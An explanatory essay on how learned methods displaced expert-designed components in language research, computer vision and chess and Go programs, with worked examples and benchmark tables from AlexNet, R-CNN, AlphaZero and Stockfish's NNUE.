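McCoy says that a rival's paper often makes one project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to "entire types of research". Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, saw older students abandon research directions where all that was left to do was apply the language model. Potts had worked on sentiment classification (deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion). He says such questions have become peripheral now that the field concentrates on generating text, and he considers this the hallmark of a paradigm shift.

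### Continuity, or a dead end

Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen with a background in linguistics, doesn't see a paradigm shift. She told Quanta Magazine that researchers have followed the same principle since the word vectors of 2013, learning from a large amount of text in the hope that this helps with something else. The 2011 results support her, since unlabelled text already provided most of the improvement there. But the skills needed still changed between 2013 and 2022, as specialists stopped having to design a network for each task and then often stopped having to train one at all. Rogers also denies that anyone has solved language, which is why she isn't worried about the field.

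Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a stronger objection. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They compared such a system to a clever octopus that imitates human messages without knowing anything about life on land. In 2025 Bender called the shift towards chatbots for every purpose "a dead end". So far her view looks wrong as a forecast of performance, at least in translation, where general language models have overtaken the dedicated engines. Her claim about meaning is harder to test. In the 2022 survey, 51% of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but only 36% thought tests using text alone could measure such understanding.

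### What linguists' knowledge does in 2026

Potts thinks this "should be an incredible moment for linguistics", and McCoy says researchers can now test questions about language that used to be largely philosophical. Much of this work uses the parts of the old pipeline to measure what newer models represent. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained small classifiers to read grammatical information from BERT's internal activity, a technique called probing. They found parts of speech in the earlier layers, then sentence structure, names, semantic roles and finally which words refer to the same thing, roughly the order in which engineers had arranged their pipelines. Later researchers have disputed how neat the sequence is.

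*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of how well transformers handle syntax. Many of the studies used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, a model should give "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". On BLiMP, a large English set of such pairs, models averaged 72%, where guessing would score 50%, and the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Models did better on agreement than on phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as the use of "any" and "ever". Researchers needed linguists' knowledge to see that these should be tested separately.

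About 85% of the probing studies recovered syntactic information, but a probing classifier may find information that the model never uses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reported that probing results fail to explain how well models do on tests of syntax. Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity and watching the output, which only 19% of the studies did. In one experiment on Google's Gemma 2B, researchers shifted the model's activity for Spanish sentences toward its activity for English ones, and the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural.

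Grammar also helps researchers test models beyond English. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) presents a benchmark covering 2,660 languages. Its questions come from an atlas in which linguists recorded nearly 200 grammatical features. Linguists' descriptions can also be used to teach models languages that have little text. Opitz and colleagues discuss an experiment in which language models had to translate using a grammar book. Even the largest models did much worse than a linguist who knew the language only from the book. Opitz and colleagues add that ordinary taggers and parsers can still process very large text collections with little computing power, for example to count the most common nouns.

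Even Opitz and colleagues, who set out to defend the relevance of linguistics, say it is no longer "front and center" in building the best systems. The research also lags behind the systems. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 62% of the results concern four models, all released by 2019. As late as September 2026, *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* describes using part-of-speech tagging to study BERT, partly because such tasks are easier to control than open-ended ones. This work can show how a transformer handles grammar, but it is weak evidence that developers of frontier models rely on linguists.

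Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend a larger role for linguistic theory, arguing that anyone who wants to explain how a model handles language must use its concepts "or else reinvent them". One group of commentators objects that language models are "useless for linguistics" because they learn probabilities from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this repeats Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument against simple word-sequence models, and that a system trained on strings can still learn the structure behind them. The interventions on Gemma and similar models favour their reply, but do not show that explanations in linguistic terms will help anyone build a better model. Futrell and Mahowald also quote Geoffrey Hinton's doubt that a network's decisions have simple explanations at all.

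Models are also getting better at linguists' work. Beguš and colleagues still needed three graduate students in linguistics to grade the trees their four models drew. In a later test, models had to pretend that "glart" could mean either a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the test's designers intended, and added that the answer might change if "glart" did not take its subject and object in the same way as "please".

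## Computer vision: hand-designed features and the ImageNet result of 2012

Specialists in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, also relied on hand-designed features in 2010. In 2012, a neural network beat their best systems by about ten percentage points in the public ImageNet contest. Some of the specialists then helped build the systems that replaced theirs, and they measured how much several of the old components still contributed.

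### A person in 3,780 numbers

A program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. These numbers change when a cloud covers the sun or a person steps to the left, so researchers first converted them into features that changed less. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in their 2005 paper *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, was a popular choice for finding people. Students at the University of Washington were still learning it in the spring of 2012.

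Take a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, roughly the shape of a standing person:

1. At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, and does the same vertically. If the differences are 40 and 30, the brightness changes by √(40² + 30²) = 50, at an angle of about 37 degrees.
2. The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 8 across and 16 down. Each cell has nine totals, one for every 20 degrees from 0 to 180. In the simplest version, this pixel adds 50 to the total for 20 to 40 degrees.
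3. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks, each two cells wide and two high. A block fits in 7 positions across and 15 down.
4. It divides the 36 numbers in each block by their overall size, so halving the contrast of the photograph leaves them unchanged.

The result is 7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 directions = 3,780 numbers. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard program for separating two classes, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is high. The SVM learned only these weights from examples, because Dalal and Triggs had already chosen the cells, directions and blocks by trying alternatives.

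### Visual words and movable parts

SIFT, which David Lowe published in 1999, describes a small patch of an image in much the same way, usually with 128 numbers, one for each of 8 directions in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. Lowe designed it to match the same spot in two photographs taken from different positions.

To recognise kinds of objects, researchers borrowed an idea from text search. In a bag of visual words, a program sorts SIFT descriptions from many images into a few thousand clusters and treats each cluster as a word. It then describes a new image by counting how often each word occurs. The counts ignore position, so a face with its eyes below its mouth gets about the same counts as a normal face. Spatial pyramids partly fixed this by counting separately in different areas of the image. Fisher vectors also recorded how the patches differed from the average of their cluster, often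 using the same kind of Gaussian mixtures as speech recognisers.

Deformable part models, introduced in 2008, combined a rough template for the whole object with about eight sharper templates for its parts. A part could move away from its usual place at a cost:

score = match of whole object + Σ (match of part − cost of moving it)

Suppose the penalty for moving a part from its usual place is half the square of the distance. If the head template scores 5 in its usual place and 8 two steps away, the program chooses the second position, because 8 − 0.5 × 2² = 6, which is more than 5. Specialists had to decide how many parts to use and whether side views of a car needed a separate model. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) points out that researchers had tuned these choices to HOG over several years.

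Some of this knowledge was very specific. In the 2012 contest, a team from Jena entered the task of telling dog breeds apart. Dogs' bodies bend too much to make good templates, so the team looked for heads, but the training data didn't mark them. Their program searched for three circles in a triangle, which stood for two eyes and a nose. It found many of the heads but failed on dark fur, in poor light and when the head was outside the picture.

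*Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) explains that a useful template had to reflect a great variety of images, but nobody could design one by hand from so many. Fei-Fei Li's group therefore concentrated on data while most of the field worked on models. Between 2007 and 2009, about 50,000 online workers helped label the 15 million images in the group's collection, ImageNet.

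### AlexNet's margin

ImageNet's annual contest began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each test image. The error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional, and took in plain pixel colours. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors. The official results from ImageNet (2012) include these best entries:

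| Team | Main method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | Neural networks | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied images only | Neural networks | 16.4% |
| Tokyo (ISI) | Fisher vectors from four kinds of feature | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors and part models | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Fisher vectors from SIFT and colour | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Colour features and SVMs | 29.6% |

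The fairest comparison is between error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, a reduction of 37%. Even the 16.4% came from averaging five networks, and a single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Li and Krishna write that the winner's accuracy was 41% higher than the runner-up's, but its error rate was about 41% lower. Its accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 73.8% for the runner-up.

Hand-designed systems had been improving slowly. On the 2010 test images, their best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in that year's contest to 25.7% in later work. Toronto's network had an error rate of 17.0% on the same images.

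The network still contained some knowledge about images. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that convolution builds in strong and mostly correct assumptions, such as that nearby pixels are related. They also trained the network on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each photograph, because these changes don't alter what object it shows. Sutton lists the search for edges among the early ideas about vision, and AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges at different angles, similar to what Dalal and Triggs had programmed.

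### Two accounts of the workshop

The Toronto team presented its result at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended and later described himself as one of the sceptics. He had believed that neural networks couldn't compete with hand-designed features, and had told Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would convince vision researchers.

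Malik recalls that the result impressed everyone but that people doubted how general it was. They wondered whether the method would also work for object detection, where a program must find every object in a scene and draw a box around it, and whether other groups could reproduce it. They also worried that training might settle on a poor solution, since no theory guaranteed a good one.

The first doubt predates AlexNet. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blog report from a deep learning workshop where Malik presented his work on body parts, describes general agreement that supporters of deep learning concentrated too much on classifying whole images. The 2012 results did include some evidence about finding objects, since one task also required a box around the object. Toronto's error rate on that task was 33.5% and Oxford's was 50.0%. But finding one labelled object per image is easier than detecting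 everything in a street.

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes an interview with an anonymous vision researcher who gives a much more dramatic account. In this version, Krizhevsky was an ignorant young man whom Hinton had locked in a room, and he humiliated the leading figures of the field, who protested that such a thing was impossible. When someone asked whether the network could cope with an image that had moved, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and Yann LeCun answered for him. The researcher says that "ten years of intelligence, fine-tuning, and sophistication" had more or less been thrown away.

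The interview is unreliable on details. The interviewee remembers an error rate of 17% and a best rival at 27.03%, and gives the network 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. Krizhevsky was not new to the subject, having written a master's thesis on learning features from small images in 2009. The question about movement is also unlikely to have puzzled him, since his team had trained the network on shifted images. The interview is better evidence of how the defeat felt to a specialist more than five years later. Malik's account is calmer and comes from a named witness, but he also had a stake in the story because his group helped to settle the argument.

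### R-CNN and the value of older knowledge

Malik's group at Berkeley tested whether AlexNet's success would extend to detection. Ross Girshick, the first author of the resulting paper, was an expert on part models and had helped to write the standard software for them. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, first released in November 2013, called their system R-CNN. It works like this:

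1. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, using cues such as colour and texture.
2. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a network almost identical to AlexNet, which produces 4,096 numbers.
3. A separate SVM for each kind of object scores these numbers.
4. If two boxes overlap too much, R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher score.

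The team used PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 kinds of object. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels sideways, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, or a third, so the detection fails. Average precision is high when a detector finds many of the objects with few false alarms, and the benchmark averages it over the 20 kinds.

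| Detector | Mean average precision, VOC 2010 |
|---|---|
| Part models with HOG | 33.4% |
| Bag of visual words, same proposals as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| Regionlets, same proposals as R-CNN | 39.7% |
| Part models with segmentation and scene context | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | 53.7% |

The bag-of-words system is the closest comparison to R-CNN because the two differ mainly in their features and classifier. It described each region with 360,000 numbers, almost 90 times as many as R-CNN used. The part-model score of 33.4% came from the software Girshick had worked on.

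Older expertise measurably improved R-CNN in several ways. The correction to the boxes, which followed an idea from part models, added 3.5 points. The team saw the need for it after analysing detection errors with an existing tool. They also used an established technique to train the SVMs on the background regions that the system was most likely to mistake for objects. The limit on how much a background region could overlap an object was surprisingly important. A limit of 0.3 worked best, and raising it to 0.5, the value in the bag-of-words system, lowered the score by 5 points.

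The region proposals probably helped most. R-CNN scored 58.5% on the 2007 version of the benchmark, while a Google system that used a network to predict object positions directly scored 30.5%. The systems differed in other ways too, so proposals may not explain the whole gap. Knowledge of neural networks was just as necessary. The R-CNN team first trained the network on ImageNet because PASCAL had too few labelled objects, and further training on PASCAL added 8 points.

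Girshick, Iandola and colleagues then kept the part model but replaced its HOG features with network features. The new version clearly outperformed the old one and slightly outperformed a version of R-CNN without extra training on PASCAL. They also showed that a part model can be written as a convolutional network, because moving a template across an image is convolution and choosing the best position for each part generalises a standard network operation. But some methods tuned to HOG had to change, including the choice of background examples.

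Girshick, Donahue and colleagues called classical vision tools and deep learning "natural and inevitable partners". Malik changed his mind and later wrote that the evidence had become quite clear within a year or two. He added that getting the training procedure to work was an art, but one that students and company researchers could learn.

The contest entries support his timing. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all teams did in 2014, so the method took about two years to become dominant. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman had entered Fisher vectors for Oxford in 2012. Their network came a close second in 2014, with an error rate of 7.3% (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The winning error rate had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification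 contest.

### Proposals, anchors and convolution

The best detectors combined hand-designed region proposals with neural networks for less than two years. *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection*, a 2025 talk by Ren, He and colleagues, identifies "hand-crafted regions" as the last piece to replace. Fast R-CNN, from 2015, ran the convolutional layers once over the whole image instead of once for each region, but it still needed proposals from a separate method. Later that year, Faster R-CNN generated the proposals with a small network that shared those layers. At each position, this network considered several standard boxes, called anchors, predicted whether each contained an object and adjusted its edges. Girshick wrote the Fast R-CNN paper alone and co-wrote the Faster R-CNN paper.

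People still had to choose the anchors' sizes and shapes. DETR, a 2020 detector, eliminated anchors by using a transformer to output a fixed-size set of boxes, some marked "no object". During training, a program matches each true object with exactly one predicted box, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no rule for deleting them.

The vision transformer (ViT), also from 2020, removed most of the convolution. It cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and attention can connect any two of them from the first layer. Trained only on ImageNet's contest images, ViT did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but it overtook them after training on hundreds of millions of images. The assumptions built into convolution helped when data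 was scarce, as the AlexNet team had argued, but enough data could replace them.

Segment Anything, released in 2023, dropped the fixed list of object types. A user can point to almost anything in a picture and get its outline.

The talk's list of prizes gives a separate timeline. Vision conferences award Test of Time prizes to influential older papers:

| Method | Published | Test of Time award | When learned methods overtook it for recognition |
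|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 1999 | 2011 | 2012 |
| Bag of visual words | 2003 | 2017 | 2012 |
| HOG | 2005 | 2015 | 2013 |
| Deformable part models | 2008 | 2018 | 2013 |
| R-CNN | 2014 | 2024 | 2015 (its proposals) |

Only SIFT won its prize before learned features had overtaken it. The prizes are given for past influence, so they are poor evidence that people building systems still use a method.

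Efros (2023), a vision researcher at Berkeley, estimated on a lecture slide that 80% of the papers from before 2013 became obsolete, but wrote that "most folks adapted". He gave no method for the estimate. Some of the older specialists were still active in 2026. Malik co-wrote a paper, listed in papers.cool's *CVPR.2026* (2026), on a system that reconstructs people's bodies from a single image. Svetlana Lazebnik, who co-invented spatial pyramid matching, helped to organise CVPR's *Workshop on "Bitter Lessons"* (2026).

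### Image generators that outline objects

Segment Anything still required a specialised design and a huge number of outlines that people had checked or drawn. In April 2026, Gabeur, Long and colleagues tried to do without both in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little further on vision tasks and called the result Vision Banana. A user can ask it to colour every skateboard pure yellow, and a simple program then reads the outline from the yellow pixels. Kaiming He, who gave the 2025 talk, is a co-author.

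On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 for labelling each pixel, against 65.2 for SAM 3, the third version of Segment Anything. Neither had trained on Cityscapes, and a specialist model that had scored 84.2. On another test, which requires a separate outline for each object, SAM 3 had trained on the test's own dataset and beat Vision Banana by 54.1 to 47.5. Specialised training therefore still improved results a lot when labelled examples of the exact task were available.

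The new approach requires its own practical knowledge. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a public recipe from November, reports that well-separated colours work best. Its developers also found that improving perception can make image generation worse. Their models' main weakness is that open image generators perceive less well than Google's, so knowing the recipe is not enough to match the best results.

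### Where geometry is still used

The specialists in HOG and SIFT had themselves displaced researchers who worked on geometry, a change in the 2000s that Efros jokingly calls a "Geometry Extinction Event". In 1999, one leading vision conference had no talks on recognition in its main programme, but by 2009 recognition dominated another leading conference. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group nevertheless produced VGG, a successful neural network, in 2014.

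Geometry relates positions in a photograph to positions in the world. If two identical cameras point the same way from slightly different places, the distance to an object is

distance = (focal length × gap between cameras) / shift of the object between the images

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.1 metres apart, and an object shifts by 20 pixels between their images, the object is 5 metres away. An error of one pixel in the shift changes the answer by about a quarter of a metre. More training data does not make this geometry obsolete, though a network may learn to estimate distance without anyone programming the geometry into it.

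Researchers disagree about how much builders will need such knowledge. 3D vision specialist Vincent Sitzmann argues that networks that go directly from images to a robot's actions may absorb much of the field, and that 3D models are another hand-made representation. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that an object's 3D shape is a measurable physical quantity. Engineers use computer vision to measure objects precisely, and virtual reality needs a correct view for each eye. The paper also notes that some 3D reconstruction models learned from only 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, while image generators use billions of pictures. It acknowledges that these models probably benefited from earlier training on ordinary images, so they need more data than the comparison suggests.

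Vision Banana gives some support to each side. It had no special geometric component, yet it estimated distances from single photographs slightly better than Depth Anything 3, a specialised model, averaging 0.929 against 0.918 on a standard accuracy measure. But its extra training for 3D tasks used artificial scenes from rendering engines, which calculate exact distances with ordinary geometry, so its developers had moved some of the geometric knowledge from the model into the training data.

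Universities still teach some classical computer vision. Lindell's *Recognition* (University of Toronto, 2025) includes a course outline that covers two-camera vision and the reconstruction of scenes from many photographs, after several weeks on neural networks. Other classical work is less well remembered. In RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2018 Daily* (2018), Efros complained that many young researchers had never heard of David Marr, whose theory of vision had shaped the field around 1980.

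Newer 3D expertise can lose its appeal quickly too. *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore* is by someone who entered the field around 2022, when networks that reconstruct a scene from photographs were most popular, and had left by 2026.

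## Chess and Go: expert-written evaluation and its replacement by learning

Chess programmers can measure quite precisely how much a piece of expert knowledge adds to a program's strength. They delete it from the program, play the old and new versions against each other thousands of times, and compare the scores. Stockfish, a free chess program written by volunteers, also has a public record of every change, with its date and test results. This makes chess a better case than vision or translation for dating when expertise lost its value.

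Programmers state playing strength in Elo points. If a program is rated *d* points above its opponent, its expected score per game (1 for a win, half for a draw) is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 90 points means an expected score of about 63%, and a lead of 250 points about 81%.

### How a program scores a position

Until 2020, Stockfish searched through possible moves and scored positions with an evaluation function, a formula that experts wrote by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this formula as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, much like the score in phrase-based translation.

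Suppose White is one pawn behind, which counts as −1. Each pawn missing from in front of a king lowers that side's score by 0.6. Black's king has lost two such pawns and White's has lost none, so White gains 1.2. The total is +0.2, so White is slightly ahead despite having one pawn fewer. Stockfish's real formula also covered trapped pieces, pawn structure, pairs of bishops and much else, with different values for the middle and the end of the game.

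The program uses these scores to compare moves. Suppose White has two options. After the first, Black can reach positions worth +0.2 or +0.4 to White, and will choose +0.2. After the second, the first reply the program examines leads to −0.5. The second option is already worse than the first, so the program can skip Black's other replies to it. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, never changes which move the program chooses.

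Programmers added riskier shortcuts that depend on knowing chess. One assumes that passing the turn would be worse than making the best move. This is nearly always true, but in some endgames any move damages the player's own position, so the program needs rules to recognise those endgames. Programs also have to play out captures before they apply the formula. Otherwise, when a queen takes a protected pawn, the program counts a gain of one pawn and misses that the queen can be captured in return.

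### Deep Blue's evaluation function

Sutton attributes Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat to "massive, deep search" and describes the winning approach as simpler than those based on human understanding. The winner, IBM's Deep Blue, had 480 custom chips and examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the team at first emphasised speed. One of Hsu's goals for an earlier machine was to see what would happen if a chess computer became about a thousand times faster.

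But speed was only part of the designers' explanation. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five factors in the victory: the chip, the parallel design, the emphasis on searching important lines more deeply, "a complex evaluation function" and a database of grandmaster games. The last two are chess knowledge. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. An earlier version, which lost to Kasparov in 1996, recognised about 6,400. Some of the added patterns dealt with weaknesses that had shown up in that match or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

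The team also more than doubled the number of chips between the two matches, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from search rather than knowledge. Deep Blue is good evidence that a program could beat the world champion without choosing moves the way people do. But it relied heavily on both search and built-in knowledge, so it gives little support to the claim that such knowledge gets in the way of search. Programmers who knew how to turn chess knowledge into a fast formula kept using that skill in the strongest programs for another two decades.

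### From human games to self-play

In Go, nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function. From 2006 the best programs judged a position mostly by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, added neural networks. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

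AlphaGo still relied on people. It first learned to predict the moves in thousands of human games, and it received a few hand-designed features as well as the positions of the stones. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that needed neither. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It also dropped the fast random games and used one network instead of two. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and after 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie. Because several parts of the design changed together, the 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of leaving out human games. Still, DeepMind's best Go program had stopped using human games about two years after the match against Fan.

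AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then tries promising moves and ends up with better probabilities, **π**. Once the game is over and the real result *z* is known, training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce

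error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The last term keeps the weights small. If the network predicted 0.3 and then lost the game, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gave each 0.5, the second term is 0.69. It would be 0.61 if the network had matched the search. Training improves the network, which makes the next search better and gives the network better moves to imitate.

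Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a much larger set of matches than the first paper:

| Program | Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Go | 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
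| AlphaZero, 2018 | Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 champion program | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

Critics objected that the first chess match allowed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on some moves than on others. According to chess24, each program had three hours plus 15 seconds a move in the 2018 matches. AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had an opening book (a store of prepared first moves), and when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the time.

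The short training times are misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate 44 million chess games, which would have taken one chip about five years. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, David Silver, who led the work, says AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than data or computation. AlphaGo Zero did need only 4 of these chips to play, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. But AlphaZero's training fits Sutton's view well. Its learning method was useful because it could turn so much computation into playing strength.

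AlphaZero relied on some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues gave it the full rules, a network laid out like the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. They gave it no chess strategy, but it discovered on its own the twelve openings that people play most often, and it learned the importance of king safety and pawn structure. The knowledge that chess experts had put into their programs was largely correct, but DeepMind no longer needed experts to supply it.

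### A small network inside Stockfish

AlphaZero scored 57.5% in the 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a lead of about 52 Elo. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation, and the Stockfish project reported that version 11, from January 2020, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Better search accounted for part of this gain, and Elo figures from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but hand-written Stockfish may well have overtaken the AlphaZero of 2018. Stockfish had not reached the plateau that Sutton predicts for built-in knowledge.

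People had tried putting neural networks into ordinary chess programs since the 1990s. An early one, NeuroChess, won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. Later ones played as well as strong grandmasters but were still far below Stockfish. The main problem was that a network took much longer than a formula to evaluate a position, so the program could search far fewer positions.

The solution, developed by shogi programmers, was NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish adopted it on 6 August 2020, according to the project's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. The network's first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece on its square. With 30 pieces on the board, computing the total from scratch takes 30 additions, but after an ordinary move the program just subtracts one old contribution and adds one new one. Even so, the network roughly halved the number of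 positions Stockfish could examine per second. Still, in a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo.

The network learned from scores that a chess program had given to millions of positions after a search. At first these scores came largely from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, so the network initially learned to imitate the expert knowledge it would soon replace.

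The developers also kept the old formula. *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820*, a test on a programmers' forum, quotes a change from the same evening that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. In lopsided positions the formula was accurate enough and faster, and using both gained about 18 Elo in a quick trial. Stockfish 12, released that September, used the network by default. Against version 11, it won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

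In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that they had kept it frozen since version 12, partly in the hope that it would lead to improvements in the network or the search, but over five releases it led to none. They still considered it probably the best formula of its kind, but removing it weakened Stockfish by only about 2 Elo over 100,000 games. By then Stockfish played about 250 Elo worse with the formula than with the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation.

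Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without any hand-written evaluation. It used a second, smaller network to score lopsided positions quickly, which was the last remaining use of the old formula. The developers removed that network too in September 2026, because it had led to bad play in some positions. Stockfish had switched to a network by default 2 years and 9 months after AlphaZero's first match, and the developers removed the old formula 5 years and 7 months after that match.

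### Chess programmers' work since 2020

Very little of the expert-written knowledge that learning replaced was wrong, and it still helps weaker programs. In 2026, the developer of Facón, a hobby chess program, discovered that a mistake had switched off its king-safety score in the middlegame. Correcting it gained 224 Elo, according to *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026).

Alpha-beta search survived, despite the doubts of AlphaZero's developers. AlphaZero instead averages the scores of many continuations, and in 2017 it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues wrote that its results called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for such games. They argued that averaging cancels out a network's mistakes, while alpha-beta passes the biggest ones on. The argument was reasonable, but less than three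 years later NNUE successfully combined a network with alpha-beta. Stockfish 18, from 2026, can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its developers are still refining the search.

Stockfish's developers adopted AlphaZero's learning method indirectly, through Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains networks by self-play in the same way. For Stockfish 19, the latest version, they used a Leela network to score hundreds of billions of positions, then trained Stockfish's own, much faster network on them. The training data no longer relies on the experts' formula either.

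Like the search, the testing system remained useful after neural networks replaced the hand-written formula. Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play the games that developers rely on when deciding whether to keep a change, and the Stockfish project reports that it can use tens of thousands of processor cores. The developers built it to tune the formula, and it tests networks just as well. Skill in writing fast code may even have gained value, since NNUE succeeded by making a network fast enough to run inside an existing search.

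Some chess knowledge has also returned. In November 2025 the developers gave the network a new kind of input, which lists the pieces that attack or defend one another. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records over half a year of work, a discussion of more than 11,000 messages and a gain of about 14 Elo on one type of processor. Neural chess programs had used similar maps of attacks before AlphaZero. Three months later the developers removed the inputs for attacks on kings. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) shows that the program became smaller without any measurable loss of strength. People now propose inputs for the network, training determines how much each one counts, and the proposals often fail testing on Fishtest.

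Some specialists moved between the methods. Matthew Lai wrote Giraffe, one of the earlier neural chess programs, as a student in 2015 and co-authored the AlphaZero paper two years later. Karen Simonyan, another co-author, had entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with hand-designed vision features.

### Perfect rules and unlimited data

Games suit self-play unusually well. A program given the rules of chess can compute the position that results from any move and determine who has won without human help. DeepMind could therefore generate as many correctly labelled games as its computing time allowed. A speech recogniser can't produce new recordings of real people, and there is no rule for deciding whether a translation is good. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and extended their claim only to games in which both players can see everything. They acknowledged that systems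 highly skilled at one task often fail when the task changes slightly.

It also matters how easily performance can be measured. Stockfish's developers could delete a quarter of their code because they knew that doing so would weaken the engine by only about 2 Elo. Translation researchers have no comparable test, since their automatic scores often differ from human judgments. They may keep a useless component for years or discard a useful one without realizing it helped.

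Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, and gave protein folding as their first example. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins with great success, but it learned mainly from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

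## Expert systems and the knowledge engineers, 1970s to 1990s

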